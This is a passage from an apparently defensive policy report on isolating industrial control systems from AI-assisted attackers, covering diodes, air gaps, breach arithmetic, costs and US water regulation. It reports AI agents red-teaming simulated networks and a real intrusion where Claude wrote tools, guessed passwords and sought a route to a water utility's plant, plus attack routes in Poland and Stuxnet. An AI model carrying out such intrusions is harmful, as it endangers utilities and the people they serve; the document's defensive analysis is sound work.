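At the water plant, this could happen if an engineer put a diode between the SCADA server and a PLC without suitable proxies. The server normally requests each reading from the PLC. The diode would block these requests, and the operator's screen would stop updating. NIST adds that lost communications can trigger a fail-safe state, in which equipment moves to a condition chosen to prevent injury or damage. A pump, for example, might stop. NIST advises operators to decide in advance how much disruption the equipment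 should tolerate before it enters that state.

NCSC notes that in an emergency, a plant may be able to keep sending readings out through a well-placed diode while it cuts its other links, so people elsewhere can still see what is happening inside.

### Cross domain solutions

If the utility needs the contractor's remote help, a cross domain solution can let selected commands in. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a common design uses two diodes, one for each direction, with filtering servers around them. The owner can then check inward traffic mainly for malicious content and outward traffic mainly for leaks.

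The contractor sends a message with fixed fields for the pump's number and its new starting level. The contractor's TCP connection ends at the gateway, which engineers call a protocol break. The gateway checks where the message came from, compares each field with the permitted values, and passes on a clean version. It drops a remote desktop session, an unexpected file or a starting level that isn't permitted, such as 20 metres. This control over what each transaction may contain distinguishes a cross domain solution from an ordinary network gateway, which mainly controls which connections may exist.

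An attacker who steals the contractor's login can still send any command the rules allow, so the owner has to choose limits that keep the plant safe even if someone uses every permitted command maliciously. This is manageable for one number with a known range but much harder for documents or software updates. The Australian Signals Directorate says that confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. It also expects a cross domain solution to cost far more to operate than other systems of similar size.

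The Australian agency's description of the design includes filtering software on servers around the diodes. Britain's NCSC advises against a design that has two diodes pointing in opposite directions and software on the trusted side to process untrusted content. For a design to count as a cross domain solution, NCSC expects hardware to check at least the structure of that content before software reads it, because the software may contain flaws. This stricter test looks more prudent now that AI has made such flaws cheaper to find.

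### An air gap

With an air gap, an operator reads the reservoir level from a screen and phones the analyst, or copies a day's readings to a USB stick. The contractor has to visit the plant to change the pump's settings.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that moving removable media between two systems effectively bridges the gap. This bridge is temporary, but it may lack the filtering and record-keeping of a cross domain solution. An outward diode helps because staff who can see readings in the office have less reason to carry USB sticks back and forth. How much protection an air gap gives in practice also depends on the other ways isolated systems can fail.

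A utility can choose a different arrangement for each link. In August 2018, after an attack on the healthcare group SingHealth, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems* (2018) set out three measures for 11 critical sectors, in order of preference. The sectors were to remove all connections to unsecured outside networks, make a connection one-way if they had strong reasons to keep it, and install a secure gateway if they needed two-way traffic.

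### How the joint guidance ranks the controls

*New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, the Australian Signals Directorate's launch notice for the joint July guidance, lists advanced AI among the developments making attackers more capable. The guidance's criterion for each control is how well it keeps vital systems apart from everything else.

Virtual local area networks (VLANs) and access lists rank lowest. A VLAN splits the traffic on shared switches into logical networks, so the plant's PLCs and the office computers could use the same switch without normally seeing each other's traffic. The agencies call such controls "minimally effective" and accept them only as a stopgap. The separation depends on settings on shared equipment, so anyone who can change those settings can remove it. *Critical Controls*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ),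 describes attackers crossing from one VLAN to another through a misconfigured switch. Access lists are still useful between zones inside the plant, but the agencies do not want them to be the only barrier between the plant and the office.

Strong encryption ranks higher, and the agencies recommend it where a utility has to use someone else's lines. Suppose a telephone company carries the traffic between the control room and the reservoir, 30 kilometres away. The company may use labels to keep its customers' traffic apart, a method called multiprotocol label switching (MPLS), but the labels do not hide the contents or guarantee separation. The agencies tell operators to treat the carrier as potentially hostile and put a dedicated encryption device at each end. An attacker inside the company's network then cannot read the traffic or forge a valid command, but can still cut the line, so the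 utility needs a plan for running the reservoir without it.

The agencies also tell operators not to rely on encryption built into the industrial equipment. They do not give a reason, but old controllers often have little computing power, and staff can update a separate encryption device without changing the controller. Attackers can target that device too, so it should accept only encrypted traffic from the carrier's side and new settings only from the plant's side.

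Physical separation is the strongest form of segmentation, because an attacker who takes over an office switch finds no plant traffic on it and no setting that would let them into the plant network. Backup power should be separated too, so that nobody can control it from a less critical network. A utility that owns its cables can reserve particular fibres for the plant. NIST says that safety requirements may make physical separation necessary.

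The agencies distinguish separation, which is how the utility builds the network, from isolation, which is its ability to disconnect the network and keep operating. A plant with its own switches and servers and one cable to the office is physically separate but still connected. Unplugging the cable isolates the plant if it needs nothing from the office. Staff may discover that the control room's logins, clocks or backups depended on an office server, so the agencies want operators to find and remove such dependencies before they need an isolation plan.

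### What cutting paths does to the odds

Some simple arithmetic shows why cheaper attacks make extra connections more dangerous. Suppose a plant has *n* independent paths that an attacker could use, and each has a probability *p* of letting an attacker in during a year. One path holds with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

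1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With ten paths at 1% each, the chance of a breach is 9.6% a year. If AI raises the probability for each path to 5%, the total rises to 40%. Cutting eight of the ten paths brings it back to 9.8%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *p* for a real plant.

Disconnection reduces *n*, while segmentation reduces *p*. Suppose the utility keeps all ten paths but puts a second barrier on each, which attackers get past one time in five. Each path then has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in (5% × 20%), and the total returns to 9.6% without any disconnection. But AI may also help attackers get past the second barrier. An outward diode can reduce *p* almost to zero for commands on its own link while still letting readings out.

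Real paths are not independent. If all ten run through the same model of firewall, one flaw could open them all. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the chance of a breach is 5% with either ten paths or two, so cutting eight doesn't reduce the risk.

Some paths are also easier to break into than others. Suppose an exposed modem has a 30% chance of letting an attacker in and nine other paths have a 1% chance each, for a combined chance of 36%. Removing the modem alone reduces this to 8.6%, while removing the other nine paths instead reduces it only to 30%. The utility therefore needs to know which path is weakest before deciding what to cut.

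Cutting a connection can also create a new path for attackers. If the utility keeps two connections with a 5% risk each, and its staff start bringing in updates on USB sticks that also carry a 5% risk, the total risk rises from 9.8% to 14%.

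## How well isolation holds against automated attackers

An AI agent working over a network cannot cross a true air gap, because no network traffic can. But many operators rely on weaker barriers, and some wrongly believe they have an air gap. Most of the evidence from 2026 therefore concerns how well firewalls and segmentation keep attackers out, and how attackers get around them.

### Twenty attacks on two simulated networks

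*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reports 20 attacks by AI agents on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. Its main question was whether investigators could still identify a hacking group by its methods if AI did the hacking, and its evidence on segmentation was a by-product.

Claude Opus 4.6 carried out every attack, each time imitating one of five state-linked groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean). A second AI agent defended the network, running on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller Alias Robotics model designed for customers to run on their own machines. The defender had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. Each combination of group, network and defender ran once.

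One network had about 20 machines and was modelled on a technology company's. The other came from a military training exercise and had about 15, split between a healthcare provider and a government agency. Each organisation had its own firewalls and directory of user accounts.

| Network | Machines lost with Opus 4.6 defending | Machines lost with alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 to 8 per run, 4.6 on average | 6 to 12 per run, 9.8 on average |
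| Military | None in five runs | None in four runs, 2 in the fifth |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten attacks on the company network as successes and none of the ten on the military network, though two of the military runs were not clear defences. They class one as a marginal defence because the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended, and another as a draw because the attacker crashed the range's own console. They also count one company run as a compromise although the attacker took only two machines, both firewalls, and their stated threshold was three machines or control of the user directory. Even so, the attackers took 72 machines on the company network and two on the military network.

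The attackers got into the company network mainly with passwords unchanged since installation. In eight of the ten runs, they took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing its machines, and used it to send commands. One attacker controlled the whole directory within 84 minutes without the defender noticing.

The same methods failed on the military network. Attackers there made more than 50,000 password guesses in one run and more than 80,000 in another. One attacker found a working e-mail login but could not use it to get past the firewall. Another used an unprotected remote-desktop service to map about 40 machines but failed to break into any of them.

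Spotting the attacker early made little difference. The fastest alarm came after eight minutes, but the attacker in that run still took every machine. On the military network, one defender never detected the attacker and still lost nothing.

### What else could explain the result

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome, but the number of segments does not explain the difference, since the company network had seven and the military one had six. The company's firewalls had preset passwords, and an attacker who controls a firewall can cross the boundary it guards. Balassone and colleagues also found that the defenders' most effective action was changing the preset passwords on security tools.

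Passwords also appear to have mattered in an earlier study of the same two networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on the military network in which alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. The attack still failed, mostly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Separating the effect of passwords from that of isolation would require repeating the attacks with strong passwords on the company network or weak ones on the military network.

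The earlier study also measured how long Opus 4.6 needed with nobody defending, which was about four hours for the company network and about 48 for the military one. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first is the better of two sessions and the second is the total of several, some of which also served to compare ways of organising the agents. The two company sessions lasted nine and a quarter hours together, so comparing totals, the military network took about five times as long.

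The attacker eventually took over the whole military network. Its breakthrough was cracking an administrator's password that gave it access to six more machines. Segmentation delayed the attack, which helps only if someone uses the time to respond.

The length of the June sessions therefore matters. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped the attackers, who had begun repeating the same scans. But in the earlier study, attackers had taken only three machines on the undefended military network by the end of the first four-hour session, and they took the whole network in a later one. Real attackers can also return the next day with a new plan.

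In a further experiment from the earlier study, an attacker captured 20 of the 30 hidden files on a simulated network of 30 machines. It missed the other ten because it never found the one open port that led to the databases. The researchers then gave an AI defender control of every machine. The defender set them all to refuse incoming traffic, and the attacker captured nothing. The defence cost $1.31 in model fees, but it made every server unreachable. The score counted only captured files, so it did not reflect the loss of service to legitimate users.

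Neither range had an air gap or any industrial controllers. One of the imitated groups, Sandworm, specialises in attacking infrastructure, but the ranges contained no pumps or breakers to attack. The results therefore apply most directly to the office network that an intruder has to cross before reaching a plant.

Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and sells AI defenders, and one works for the company that supplied the ranges. Their finding that segmentation protected better than AI detection does not obviously benefit Alias Robotics. Their claim that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6 deserves more caution, because it favors Alias Robotics' own product and because alias2-mini lost twice as many machines on the company network.

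Opus 4.6 is also no longer the strongest attacker, since Mythos Preview has completed Cooling Tower, AISI's seven-step simulated industrial attack. An earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean it was weak at attacking industrial systems. The test begins after the attacker has gained a foothold, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI was building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

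*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested frontier systems on another set of simulated networks, concluded in June that they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". This is reassuring about a single attempt, but less so about an attacker who can afford many.

### A password that held in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into Mexican government organisations and Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the ones about the utility.

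Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts the AI had written. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while the GPT models sorted the stolen data and reported on it in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which it kept revising as attempts failed. Its techniques were publicly known, and Dragos thinks the AI contributed speed by cutting days or weeks of programming to hours.

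The attacker entered the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running a vNode gateway, which passes data between the plant and the office. It identified the server as a likely route to the plant, though nobody had told it to look for industrial equipment. A single password protected the login page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and others related to the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control network.

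Dragos does not describe an air gap, and the office network could clearly reach the gateway's login page. Claude failed to log in only because the password was not on its list. If it had been a default password, the attacker would have got into the gateway and might have gone on to the plant. A data diode between the plant and the gateway would have blocked commands over that link even if Claude had guessed the password.

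One failed attempt cannot show how often such barriers hold. This attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment and may have given up sooner than a saboteur would. Investigators learned of the attempt only because they recovered the files.

The case is better evidence about who might attack a plant. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that many more criminals know how to attack office networks than industrial ones, and that AI can now direct those criminals towards industrial networks. Operators can no longer assume that an intruder in the office network will overlook the plant.

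Dragos concludes that firewalls, segmentation and good passwords remain necessary but will not be enough as AI improves, so operators also need to monitor their industrial networks. This is plausible, but Dragos sells such monitoring, and the measure that worked in Monterrey was preventive.

### Poland's exposed firewalls

The attackers who struck Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 met weaker barriers. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that handles such attacks, describes their aim as purely destructive in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

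Every affected wind or solar farm used a FortiGate device as both its firewall and its entrance for remote workers. The entrance was open to the internet and required only a password. Many sites had divided their networks into VLANs, but this did not stop the attackers, who had administrator rights on the device that enforced the division. They then logged in to much of the equipment with default passwords and disabled it. At most sites they loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that link the farm to the grid operator.

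The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Polish grid operators usually require these sites to communicate with them over a simple serial link, which limited the danger by making it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to reach the operator's network.

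The attackers had been inside the large heating plant's network for months when they released a program to destroy its data. Security software detected the first damaged files and stopped the program on more than 100 machines. This is a counterexample to the simulations, because detection worked after the outer barrier had failed.

AI played little visible part. The attackers used a default password, which required no AI. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in the program used against the manufacturing company. The function was meant to destroy files quickly but was slower than simply overwriting them.

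The outcome in all these cases depended heavily on who controlled the device at the boundary. In the company simulation and at the Polish wind farms, intruders took control of the firewalls, and segmentation then gave little protection. In Monterrey and in most of the military runs, the intruders did not get past the boundary device.

### A private network that was not private

Attackers hit a second, smaller heating plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, on the same morning. A steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped, but customers did not lose heat. Maintenance work was under way, so the plant first blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others, and spent more than three months working out how the attackers had got in.

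The trail led to a PLC with a built-in mobile modem. CERT Polska checked whether the device had been exposed to the internet and found that it had not. Its SIM card connected it to a private APN, a closed part of a mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs the route:

1. The attackers entered a wind farm through its FortiGate device and found a mobile router there.
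2. The router had the required serial link to the farm's controller. It also had an ordinary network cable to the rest of the site, and nobody had set rules for its administration page.
3. The attackers logged in to the router and used it to reach the private APN, which allowed any connected device to contact any other.
4. They scanned the APN and found the heating plant's PLC, which still had its default password.
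5. Through that PLC they reached the plant's control network, which they explored for a week before stopping three other PLCs and locking the staff out of them with a password.

The attackers also tried to log in to the plant's firewall from the inside. They failed, but by then they did not need it. A diagram of the plant would have shown no internet connection at this point, but its security depended on a wind farm's firewall and a setting on someone else's mobile network.

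CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. It found the same setting at many Polish organisations and believes the setting is also widespread abroad. It advises operators who cannot check a private APN's configuration to trust it no more than they would trust the internet.

### How attackers get across an air gap

Even after every network cable and modem is removed, people can still carry malware in on portable devices. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is the best-known example. The worm spread by USB stick, using flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not yet know about, and searched for the Siemens software that engineers use to program PLCs. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

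The air gap made the Stuxnet attack expensive but did not prevent it. Stuxnet's makers could not count on sending it commands once it was inside the plant, so they had to build in everything it would need, including a description of the equipment to attack. This took detailed knowledge of that plant and probably the resources of a state.

Suppliers provide another way in. Investigators traced Stuxnet's earliest infections to a handful of Iranian industrial companies, and its makers most likely expected someone from those companies to carry it into the plant. A technician's laptop can be as dangerous as a USB stick because the technician uses it on other networks and then plugs it directly into the controllers, behind all the barriers. Some suppliers also have their own connections into customers' networks. The Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2003 over a contractor's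 connection that bypassed the firewall, and attackers have used contractors' links to get into South Korean firms despite the country's network separation rule.

Software updates carry a similar risk, since an isolated plant still has to get them from outside. In 2014, security researchers found that a group known as Dragonfly had hidden malware in software that industrial suppliers offered for download. A plant that copied such a file across its air gap would have infected itself. Digital signatures can show whether anyone has altered a file since the manufacturer signed it, but only if the equipment checks them. At the Polish wind farms, some controllers could check signatures, but none had the feature switched on. They also had a known flaw that would have let the attackers bypass the check.

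Forgotten links are probably the easiest failures to fix once found. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators who isolate a system to keep testing whether traffic can pass between it and other networks, and to set alarms for when it can. These tests check the actual network, which may differ from the intended one shown in a diagram. They can still miss a modem that is switched off during the test, or a link like the one in Poland that starts on another company's premises.

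### What isolation makes worse

The same agencies list three risks that isolation creates. The system may miss security patches, people outside can see less of what is happening inside, and staff rely more on removable media that may carry an infection. Operators often scan USB sticks on a separate computer before using them, but if that computer is also isolated, it may not receive the updates it needs to recognise new malware.

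The attack on the Polish heating plant shows why outside visibility matters. Staff reset the damaged PLCs to get the plant running again, which erased the PLCs' records, and the attackers had wrecked the PLC they came in through. CERT Polska worked out much of the attackers' route from the mobile operator's logs. It had recognised the plant's fault as an attack only because it could compare the fault with events elsewhere. Staff at an isolated plant can still phone for help, but someone there first has to suspect that a turbine stopped because of an attack rather than a technician's mistake.

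Isolation may also make staff less careful. The Polish PLC still had its default password, on a network that its users considered private. An attacker who gets past the barrier may then face few other defenses.

### Which routes AI makes cheaper

AI helps attackers most when they still have a connection to the target. It can sort through network scans, recognise a gateway and try likely passwords, as Claude did in Monterrey. The Polish attackers began scanning the private APN eleven days before the attack, and an AI agent could probably have identified the heating plant's PLC sooner. Forgotten links become more dangerous because an attacker no longer needs a patient expert to find them.

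Suppliers also become easier targets because their offices run ordinary software, in which AI is already good at finding flaws. One supplier may serve hundreds of plants. An operator that isolates a plant but accepts updates and laptops from a poorly protected supplier has moved part of the risk to a company it does not control.

AI helps an attacker much less when a USB stick has to get into a building, because somebody still has to carry it in, knowingly or not. AI could make the malware on the stick cheaper to write, but the malware needs the right details of the plant, and its authors cannot correct mistakes once it is inside. ZionSiphon failed because of a mistake of this kind.

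The worm that Guan and colleagues built could weaken this last protection, because it carries its own model and needs no instructions from outside. A model small enough to run on one graphics processor would also fit on a large USB stick. But the worm needs a graphics processor somewhere on the network it invades, and operators have little reason to put one in a control room. This obstacle may shrink as smaller models improve, or if plants install graphics processors to run their own AI tools.

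### Whether an unpatched system becomes easier prey

An isolated system that has missed years of patches is easier to take over once something gets in. Davis-Besse is an early example. The plant had not installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Slammer used, although the fix had been available for six months when the worm arrived. AI increases the danger because it can turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

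Whether isolation still reduces the overall risk depends on two probabilities. Let *e* be the chance that an attacker gets in during a year, and *s* the chance that one who gets in does serious damage. The chance of serious damage is then:

*e* × *s*

In an invented example, a connected, regularly patched plant has a 10% yearly chance of a break-in and a 30% chance that a break-in leads to serious damage, so its yearly risk of serious damage is 3%. Isolation cuts the chance of a break-in to 1%, but missed patches raise the chance that a break-in leads to serious damage to 90%. The yearly risk falls to 0.9%, so isolation is still worthwhile. But if USB sticks and a forgotten modem keep the chance of a break-in at 4%, the yearly risk is 3.6%, and the plant would have been safer connected and patched.

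Since *s* cannot exceed 100%, missed patches can multiply this plant's risk by at most 3.3. A real air gap should easily cut break-ins by a larger factor, but one that exists only on a diagram may not. This added risk is also smaller for industrial equipment than for office computers, because many connected plants install patches only at yearly shutdowns anyway. The calculation leaves out how much damage a break-in does, which could grow if reduced visibility lets an intruder stay longer.

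AI raises *e* for a connected plant and *s* for an unpatched one, which increases both the value of a sound air gap and the danger of a leaky one. An operator can limit *s* without reconnecting anything by bringing in checked patches during planned shutdowns and dividing the isolated network into zones. Changing default passwords usually doesn't require a shutdown, and it would have closed the route attackers used into the Polish heating plant.

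## What isolation costs, and when it pays

An operator pays for isolation every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Much of the cost is wages, because people have to do the work that the connection used to do. Published figures cover only some of the costs, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the rest.

### What the operator pays for

Remote access lets one employee watch many sites. According to the *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023) from FEMA, the US disaster agency, an hour of private-sector labour cost employers an average of $40.23 at the end of 2022. At that rate, keeping one person at a site around the clock costs about $352,000 a year. It also takes more than four full-time employees, whom a small utility may struggle to find. Visiting ten pumping stations every day would cost less, about $147,000 a year if each visit takes an hour including the drive.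 Engineers who can repair control systems earn more than the average worker, so both figures are probably too low.

Collecting data by hand is slow as well as expensive. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US Defense Department research programmes on energy and the environment, found that staff often collect data on energy-saving projects by fetching hard drives from the site. This can cost thousands of dollars in travel and labour, and the data may be six months old. A utility cannot use readings that old to forecast demand or decide when to fill its reservoirs. If it spends $300,000 a year on electricity for pumping, and live data would save it 5% by letting it pump when power is cheap, then going without that data costs it $15,000 a year.

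A data diode preserves most of that saving because readings can still leave the plant. SERDP-ESTCP's *2021 ESTCP Project of the Year Award for Installation Energy and Water* describes the winning device, a diode from Fend that costs about $5,000, a twentieth of what diodes often cost. Owl Cyber Defense, another manufacturer, advertises a simple model from $3,200 for bulk orders in its *7 Myths About Data Diodes*. Army and Navy testers tried to send data backwards through Fend's device and failed. The trial, in which Fend took part, also found that some projects produce too much data for such devices and that others need extra equipment to convert the data. For a small plant with one link, a diode may now cost less than the site visits that replace remote commands.

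Physical separation requires a second set of switches, servers and backup power. The expense depends heavily on distance, since a reservoir 30 kilometres away may need its own fibre or radio link. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security information centre, warns that many utilities cannot physically isolate every site. Disconnecting only in a crisis is also expensive, because companies would have to keep equipment and staff on standby. ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure* quotes Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic, who expects many companies to refuse to pay for them.

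Repairs also take longer when the supplier has to travel. The utility pays for the trip, but its customers may lose more. FEMA values a day without drinking water at $138 per person, so prolonging an outage by half a day in a town of 10,000 costs about $690,000. Most faults should not cause an outage if staff can run the pumps by hand.

Some operations cannot be done manually, however much an operator spends. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) point out in *CCE Phase 1* that infrastructure operators have automated some functions because people cannot respond quickly enough to keep the system safe and reliable.

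### Four operators compared

| Operator | What its connections do | What happens without them | What it could isolate most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small water utility | Save staff from driving to each site | Controllers keep pumping, and staff read levels and change settings on site | Pumps and treatment equipment, perhaps with an outward diode |
| Transmission grid | Keep supply and demand in balance across a region | Operators cannot balance the system fast enough by hand | The control network as a whole, with its internal links intact |
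| Hospital | Carry records, test results and orders | Staff use paper and telephones, which slows treatment | Building controls and some medical equipment |
| Bank | Carry customers' payments | Most business stops | Internal systems and backup copies of accounts |

The water utility can come closest to full isolation. Its reservoirs hold spare water, so reading their levels an hour late rarely matters.

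A transmission company cannot use people in place of its network connections. Staffing 200 substations around the clock would cost about $70 million a year at FEMA's average rate, and the staff would still be too slow. Freeman and colleagues note that a control centre may oversee hundreds or thousands of substations and dozens of power stations, and that automatic equipment detects faulty lines and routes power around them. The company can cut its control network off from its offices, its suppliers and the internet, but it must keep the links between the control centre and the substations.

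An attack that closes a hospital's emergency department could kill patients. FEMA's method for valuing a hospital closure includes the deaths that result when patients have to travel further, and it values each life at $12.5 million. Isolating the hospital's systems could also kill patients by delaying urgent test results, so the case for isolation is much stronger for heating controls than for the laboratory.

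Complete isolation would put most banks out of business. A bank can still separate its internal systems from the internet, though this slows office workers down, as it did in Singapore.

### A rule for deciding

An operator should disconnect a system when:

(*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>) × *L* > *B*

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> is the chance of a serious breach in a year if the system stays connected, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the chance if it is disconnected. *L* is the loss from a serious breach. *B* is the connection's yearly value minus the cost of maintaining and protecting it. The left side is the average yearly loss that disconnection avoids, and the right side is what the operator gives up.

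Take an invented water utility whose connection is worth $60,000 a year and which would lose $2 million in a serious breach.

| Situation | *q*<sub>1</sub> | *q*<sub>0</sub> | Yearly loss avoided | Best choice for the utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1% | 0.5% | $10,000 | Stay connected |
| AI helps attackers | 5% | 1% | $80,000 | Disconnect |
| Connected AI defences help the utility | 3% | 1% | $40,000 | Stay connected |

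Nobody knows these probabilities for a real plant, but the utility does not need exact values. It should disconnect if it believes doing so would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach by more than three percentage points, because $60,000 is 3% of $2 million. It may want to disconnect for a smaller reduction if a $2 million loss would bankrupt it, because under this rule a rare disaster is no worse than a steady expense with the same average.

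The last row leaves out the cost of the AI defences. If they cost more than $20,000 a year, the connection is worth less than $40,000 and the utility should disconnect after all. Security can easily cost that much. According to The Record's *New York unveils new cyber regulations, $2.5 million grant program*, the state estimates that its proposed rules would cost water systems serving 3,300 to 50,000 people up to $150,000 a year, and larger ones up to $5 million. Just listing a system's computers and controllers could cost a smaller utility $25,000.

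The utility may also keep part of the connection's value. Suppose $40,000 of the $60,000 comes from readings that leave the plant. With an outward diode, the utility loses only the other $20,000 and spends about $1,000 a year on the device, which costs $5,000 and lasts five years. If the diode reduces the risk as much as full isolation would, it is worth installing even with the AI defences in place.

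### Losses that fall on others

The $2 million covers only the utility's own loss. Suppose an outage would cost the town a further $3 million, which at FEMA's rate is roughly what 10,000 people lose if they have no water for two days. With the total loss at $5 million and the AI defences in place, disconnecting would avoid $100,000 a year in expected losses, well above the $60,000 that the connection is worth. Disconnecting would therefore benefit the utility and the town taken together, but the utility would stay connected because its own share of the avoided losses is only $40,000.

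A subsidy of slightly more than $20,000 a year would persuade the utility to disconnect, and the town's expected losses would fall by $60,000. A law requiring disconnection would have the same effect on safety, but the utility would bear the cost and probably pass it on in water bills. Subsidising security can also reduce the risk, but it makes the connection cheaper to keep.

Organisations may also misjudge the risk to themselves. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, study what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software and spend little on security. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Cheaper attacks make such firms more likely targets, but Murphy and Stone expect most of them to spend more on security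 only after suffering serious damage. In the example, a utility that still believed *q*<sub>1</sub> was 1% would stay connected even when disconnecting was in its own interest.

Attacks on many utilities at once would add to the losses. Freeman and colleagues warn that if attackers sabotaged a device used throughout an electric utility's territory, the company might not have enough workers to repair or replace every unit. Neighbouring water utilities that use the same controller could face a similar shortage, and each would wait longer for repairs because they would need the same engineers.

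### The failed federal rule for water

In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems. It told states in a memorandum that existing regulations required them to assess the cybersecurity of operational technology (OT) during their regular audits of these systems, called sanitary surveys, or in an equivalent process. The EPA did not order utilities to disconnect anything.

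Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued over EPA's March 2023 cybersecurity memorandum, and two water industry associations joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July. EPA withdrew it in October because of the lawsuit, as Fox (2023) told state regulators in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*.

The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2023) had argued that EPA bypassed the process Congress had set up for water security and did not properly consult the public. It also feared that the audits' disclosure requirements would expose weaknesses to attackers, and that state inspectors lacked the expertise to judge cybersecurity. Iowa's attorney general said in *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023) that the rule would have significantly raised water prices in small and rural systems.

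The rule may have been worthwhile despite higher prices, because the customers who pay them also bear most of the harm from an outage. The complaint about inspectors is more persuasive, because an audit could do harm if the inspector overlooked a modem and the utility then assumed its systems were safe.

EPA still has little authority over cybersecurity at water systems. It can require them to assess their risks and keep emergency plans, and can act on critical flaws in an emergency (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*). After the attacks on water systems in the summer of 2026, two Democratic senators introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let EPA order utilities to fix weaknesses it finds. *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) calls the bill effectively a second attempt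 at the 2023 approach. The Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee argued that utilities needed more resources. A rival bill would have the industry write its own standards through a certified body, as the electricity industry does (Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) compares the two). AWWA had asked for a similar arrangement, overseen by EPA, in 2023.

The senators' bill also proposes $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, and about 45,000 of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. An equal split among all the systems would give each about $12,000 a year, which is less than the subsidy in the example above and far below New York's upper estimate for a small system's security. Non-cash help has reached only a few utilities so far. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026)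 reported in November that more than 100 systems had contacted the Water Watch Center since it opened in August.

### New York's reward for isolation

New York adopted its own water cybersecurity rules in March 2026, and one official said the state could not wait for "stalled federal mandates". The state offers each utility up to $50,000 for a security assessment and $100,000 for upgrades, according to The Record's *New York cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*. The $2.5 million fund could pay the maximum to only 16 utilities. The drinking-water rules alone cover 318 publicly owned systems, and they exclude systems serving 3,300 people or fewer.

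The rules also give some operators a reason to disconnect. From March 2027, New York wastewater plants designed to treat at least ten million gallons a day will have to monitor and log their network activity. The state Department of Environmental Conservation's *6 NYCRR Part 750 Cybersecurity Amendments* exempt a plant if its OT has no connection to its office or outside networks, or if it sends data out only through devices that cannot carry anything in, such as diodes. The state estimated that logging systems for large drinking-water utilities would cost up to $54,000. Only connected plants have to bear the expense of logging, so the rule reduces *B*.

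However, each municipality certifies its own compliance, so a plant with a forgotten modem could claim the exemption in good faith and skip the monitoring that might have revealed the modem.

### The argument for redesign

Steffenson makes a different case for changing these systems in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. He manages research on the sabotage of critical systems at the US Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory. He argues that organisations put off dealing with the security problems their connections created, and that for thirty years defenders caught up each time attackers found a new method. He says the delay worked only because defenders never fell too far behind to catch up, and that AI now lets more attackers move faster.

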